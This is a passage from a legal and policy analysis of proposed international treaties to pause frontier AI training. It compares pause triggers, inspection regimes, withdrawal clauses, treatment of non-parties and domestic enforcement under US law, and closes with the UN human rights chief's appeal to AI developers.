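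The draft provides two ways to stop an individual run. Before any run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, an American and a Chinese inspector at the facility must both approve it in writing, and either may refuse. Once a run has started, the technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. The pause lasts until the technical body considers it safe to continue. The order can also cover a whole "class of training runs", which comes close to a general pause.

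Either Council member may veto the technical body's decisions, so Washington and Beijing could each block an order against their own developers. Other parties have no veto. If France joined, the two inspectors could stop a French company's run in a French data centre without France having a vote. The Council could even amend the treaty without France's consent, which would be lawful because France would have agreed to that procedure by joining. The ozone treaty also binds dissenters, but it gives every party a vote on new limits. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council as quick and realistic about who leads in AI, but it would still give India or France a strong reason to stay out.

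Scholefield and colleagues would let AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in countries such as Britain, the United States and Japan, decide when a pause is required. The institutes would set the threshold and test models above it during development. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the parties would have to ensure that its developer paused. A government that disagreed would apparently still have to comply. But the proposal includes no voting rule for the institutes, so it is unclear whether the United States would have to act if the British institute wanted a pause and the American one did not.

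Test results are also a disputed basis for an order. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that passing a test for a dangerous ability does not prove that a model is dangerous. A model may answer hard questions about biology and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A cap on the size of training runs avoids these disputes but also stops some harmless runs.

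In most of the earlier proposals, and in Finke's design, a state accepts the cap by joining, so a vote is needed only to change it.

| Design | Trigger | Who decides | Is a dissenting party bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement, November 2025 | A run above 10<sup>24</sup>, or worrying results in a smaller one | The treaty text for the cap; the technical body for other orders | Yes, but the United States and China can each veto orders |
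| Conditional treaty, March 2025 | An unacceptable risk in a model above the threshold | AI safety institutes | Apparently, though there is no rule for when the institutes disagree |
| Paper on objectives and exit, July 2026 | A run above the agreed cap | The parties, when they sign | Yes, for five years, unless it withdraws |

### Inspection

A pause order is of little use if nobody can tell whether developers have obeyed it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into declared facilities. Each party would also update its register of those chips at least every 90 days and report all the training code and data to the technical body before a monitored run.

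If credible evidence pointed to a hidden site, inspectors could demand access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But the Council would have to approve each of these challenge inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council's members vote to stop it. To make up for their weaker rule, Scher and colleagues rely on American and Chinese intelligence services to check on each other, and on whistleblower protections.

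### How the pause would end

The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might lift the restrictions once researchers had solved safety problems reliably for years and had established a consensus on how to control superintelligence, among other conditions. Since the Council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the cap in place by refusing to change it. The whaling moratorium has lasted since the 1980s for a similar reason.

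Under Finke's proposal, the treaty would end after five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Deadlock would therefore tend to end the restrictions, whereas under the 2025 draft it would prolong them.

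A fixed term makes it easier for a hesitant government to sign. As Finke notes, it also lets companies prepare for the end date by investing beforehand. If most companies expected the treaty to lapse, the parties could face a race the day it did.

### Withdrawal

Finke's case for a right to leave on four months' notice has five steps:

1. Governments' views of AI's risks and benefits are likely to change quickly. A government that has no lawful way out is more likely to break the treaty, so it should have one.
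2. A typical reason to leave would be a rival outside the treaty. Suppose a state that was well behind obtains enough chips for a run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them.
3. The parties should be free of the cap soon enough to stay ahead of that state, so the notice period should be no longer than the construction.
4. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest completion of any frontier facility so far took around four.
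5. The notice period should therefore be four months.

About a quarter of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had a shorter notice period than Finke's figure. He acknowledges that his figure assumes the parties can neither prevent nor foresee an outsider's growth. If they tracked chips worldwide, they would have more warning and could accept a longer period.

The argument is reasonable for the case it describes, but the clause would also apply to other cases. Finke would allow withdrawal for extraordinary events, and in arms control treaties each state normally decides for itself whether such events have put its supreme interests at risk. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many parties still dispute that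 its withdrawal was valid. Finke would leave out the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This long notice period protects the remaining states, unlike Finke's short one, which protects the departing state. Losing the chips would remove most of the reason to leave, but by the first step of Finke's argument, a government with so little to gain from leaving lawfully might cheat instead.

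States might still be able to withdraw from a treaty that had no withdrawal clause. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal from such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Article 62 also allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks the rise of a non-party could be such a change. This is doubtful, because Article 62 requires that the parties did not foresee the change, and anyone drafting an AI treaty would have non-parties in mind. The International Court of Justice rejected a similar plea from Hungary in 1997, in a dispute over dams on the Danube, and said that such pleas should succeed only in exceptional cases.

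### States that stay out

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. If the United States, China and 150 other countries capped training, a country that had not joined could still lawfully train above the cap. A cap could bind outsiders only if it became customary law or if the Security Council imposed it.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, only parties may own or operate chips that could contribute to superintelligence without supervision. The parties can enforce this rule against an outsider only through their own conduct. They can refuse to sell it chips or chip-making equipment. Trade law generally forbids export bans but has a security exception, which the United States already invokes for its controls on chips. The parties can also forbid their own companies and citizens to train models in the outsider's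 territory. Trager and colleagues propose that states restrict trade in AI products with any country that an international organization has not certified as meeting its standards.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily join a treaty that China had signed. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could instead declare itself bound by its terms and admit inspectors, as it does for nuclear safeguards.

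Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues would let a party, as a last resort, sabotage an outsider's AI project, seize its chips or destroy its data centres by military force. They base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article recognises the right "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but a training run is not an attack, and nobody may know whether it would lead to one. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter.

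The parties to an AI treaty could promise not to retaliate against each other for such strikes, but they could not make that promise on behalf of the country they bombed. If AI agents from that country had already done serious harm abroad, the countries harmed might lawfully respond with countermeasures, such as suspending a trade agreement, but countermeasures may not include force.

### From the treaty to a private data centre

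Like a Security Council order, a treaty of this kind would bind states, not companies. If the technical body ordered a pause to a training run in Texas, it would address the order to the United States, which would breach the treaty if it let the run continue. The EU has direct powers over developers, but elsewhere the government would need domestic law to impose the order on the company.

The leading American case on this gap is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for his part in the rape and murder of two girls. The police had not told him that he could contact his consulate, though a treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexicans, including his. The United States had promised in the UN Charter to comply with the Court's decisions.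 President George W. Bush told state courts to carry out the review, but the Texas courts refused.

The Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the ruling created an international duty for the United States, but held that American courts did not have to enforce it. Each member of the UN "undertakes to comply" with the International Court of Justice's decisions under the UN Charter, which Roberts read as a promise of future action by the political branches. Such a treaty is not self-executing, so courts cannot apply it until a statute puts it into effect. The president could not turn it into domestic law alone, because that power belonged to Congress. The three dissenters thought that the treaties already bound the state courts.

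Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, although the International Court of Justice had just ordered the United States to prevent it. The execution was lawful under American law, but the Court later found that the United States had breached the order, which was binding under international law.

An AI treaty might not bind American companies until Congress passed a law to implement it. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party "agrees to ban and prohibit" training above the cap, which an American judge would probably read as a promise to pass such a law. If Congress had not done so when an order to pause arrived, a company could continue its training run, and other states could only complain. Drafters could try to make the treaty self-executing, so that courts could enforce it without a new law, but American lawyers generally think that criminal penalties would still require a statute.

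Scher and colleagues recognize this problem and point to the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. The Senate approved that treaty in April 1997, but Congress took another 18 months to pass the law that applied it to private companies. A similar delay for an AI treaty would be longer than most proposed pauses. The safest course would be for Congress to pass a similar law for AI before the treaty took effect.

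The law would also have to keep up with changes to the cap. In the 2006 case on methyl bromide, a federal court refused to enforce later decisions by the parties to the ozone treaty. Congress could avoid that result by letting an agency adopt each new threshold as a regulation, but the agency would have to act quickly because some changes would take effect at once. The research ban would be harder to put into law because an American ban on publishing AI research would face a First Amendment challenge. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the similar rules on nuclear secrets are constitutional.

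China's government would face fewer such obstacles, since a court is unlikely to block its orders to companies. American negotiators could therefore promise less with confidence than their Chinese counterparts, and Beijing would have good reason to ask the United States to pass its statute first.

### The appeal to developers

An international official can also appeal directly to companies without a treaty. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said in a speech that he would ask AI developers to take the steps "within their control", according to The Free Press Journal's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity UN rights chief warns*. The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* reported that in his letter of 14 September 2026, he asked companies to strengthen their monitoring of models, share lessons from incidents and immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement in frontier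 development until research had made the practice safe.

This limit is the closest of his requests to a pause. It specifies an activity and an end condition, but it has no threshold, and nobody is responsible for deciding when the practice has become safe. It is also narrower than a training pause, because a company could still train a larger model in the usual way.

Türk wanted states that host frontier developers to require independent checks of what AI agents can do, with access to the models and test environments, and to make companies report serious incidents. He also wanted an independent body to be able to investigate those incidents at once. He called cooperation within the industry an "urgently needed first step" but "nowhere near sufficient", a phrase that Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’: Türk* (2026) also quotes. dpa-AFX's *UN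 Rights Chief Calls For Tighter AI Rules To Avoid 'existential Risks'* quotes him as saying that the few host states have "a particular obligation" to hold companies to account.

The letter creates no legal duty for the companies. The General Assembly tasked Türk's office with promoting human rights, mainly through advice and dialogue with governments, and gave it no power to instruct businesses. Under the UN's 2011 principles on business and human rights, companies should respect those rights, but the principles are not binding either. Talks on a binding agreement in this field began more than a decade ago, and UN News (2025) reported that Türk supported continuing them. Such an agreement would probably still leave each state to regulate its own companies.

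Türk's request to governments has a better legal basis, because states that have ratified human rights treaties already have duties under them. In June 2026 his office published a report on what those duties require throughout the life cycle of AI systems, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. But a developer that ignores his letter faces only public opinion and whatever national law applies.

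### Treaties, national rules and voluntary restraint

Scholefield and colleagues give three reasons for preferring a treaty to national rules alone. The supply chain for AI chips crosses many borders, so checking compliance requires cooperation. Harm from AI can also cross borders. Finally, a government that fears falling behind its rivals may neglect safety.

The fear of falling behind is the most important of the three for a pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. If only the United States and China paused, Scher and colleagues think others would catch up within a couple of years. Under a treaty, a government that stops can expect its rivals to stop too.

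Critics reply that a treaty would take too long because the United States and China are rivals and regulate AI differently. Some researchers would therefore build on declarations, standards and existing institutions. Events in 2026 gave the critics some support, since the agreement that the Global Call for AI Red Lines had requested did not exist in September (The Next Web, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026).

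Steven Hoffman and colleagues concluded in a 2022 study, which Scholefield and colleagues cite, that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. Trade and finance treaties did better, as did treaties with means of enforcement. The finding counts against a vague AI treaty more than against one with inspections and export controls.

National law is faster than a treaty and reaches companies directly. Congress could cap training in the United States without asking any other government, and would have to pass much the same law to carry out a treaty. Acting alone makes sense for measures that would barely reduce the American lead, such as secure testing and incident reports. It could also make sense for a short pause in an emergency. A halt of several years would be very hard to sustain without some assurance about China.

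Voluntary restraint is quicker still, since a company can stop its own training run the same day. But it can resume just as quickly, and its competitors may not trust it to hold off. If rival American companies agreed to slow development, they might breach antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, so they would probably want the government's approval first.

As an option between a full treaty and acting alone, the United States and China could each pass a law with the same cap, to take effect only when the other's did. Either could repeal its law, and no international body could order a pause, but neither side would have to accept the other's veto. They would still need a way to check on each other. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with a joint declaration and secure lines of communication, after which each government would notify the other before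 its largest training runs. The notices would not limit those runs, but each government could compare them with its own intelligence before it had to rely on the other's word.
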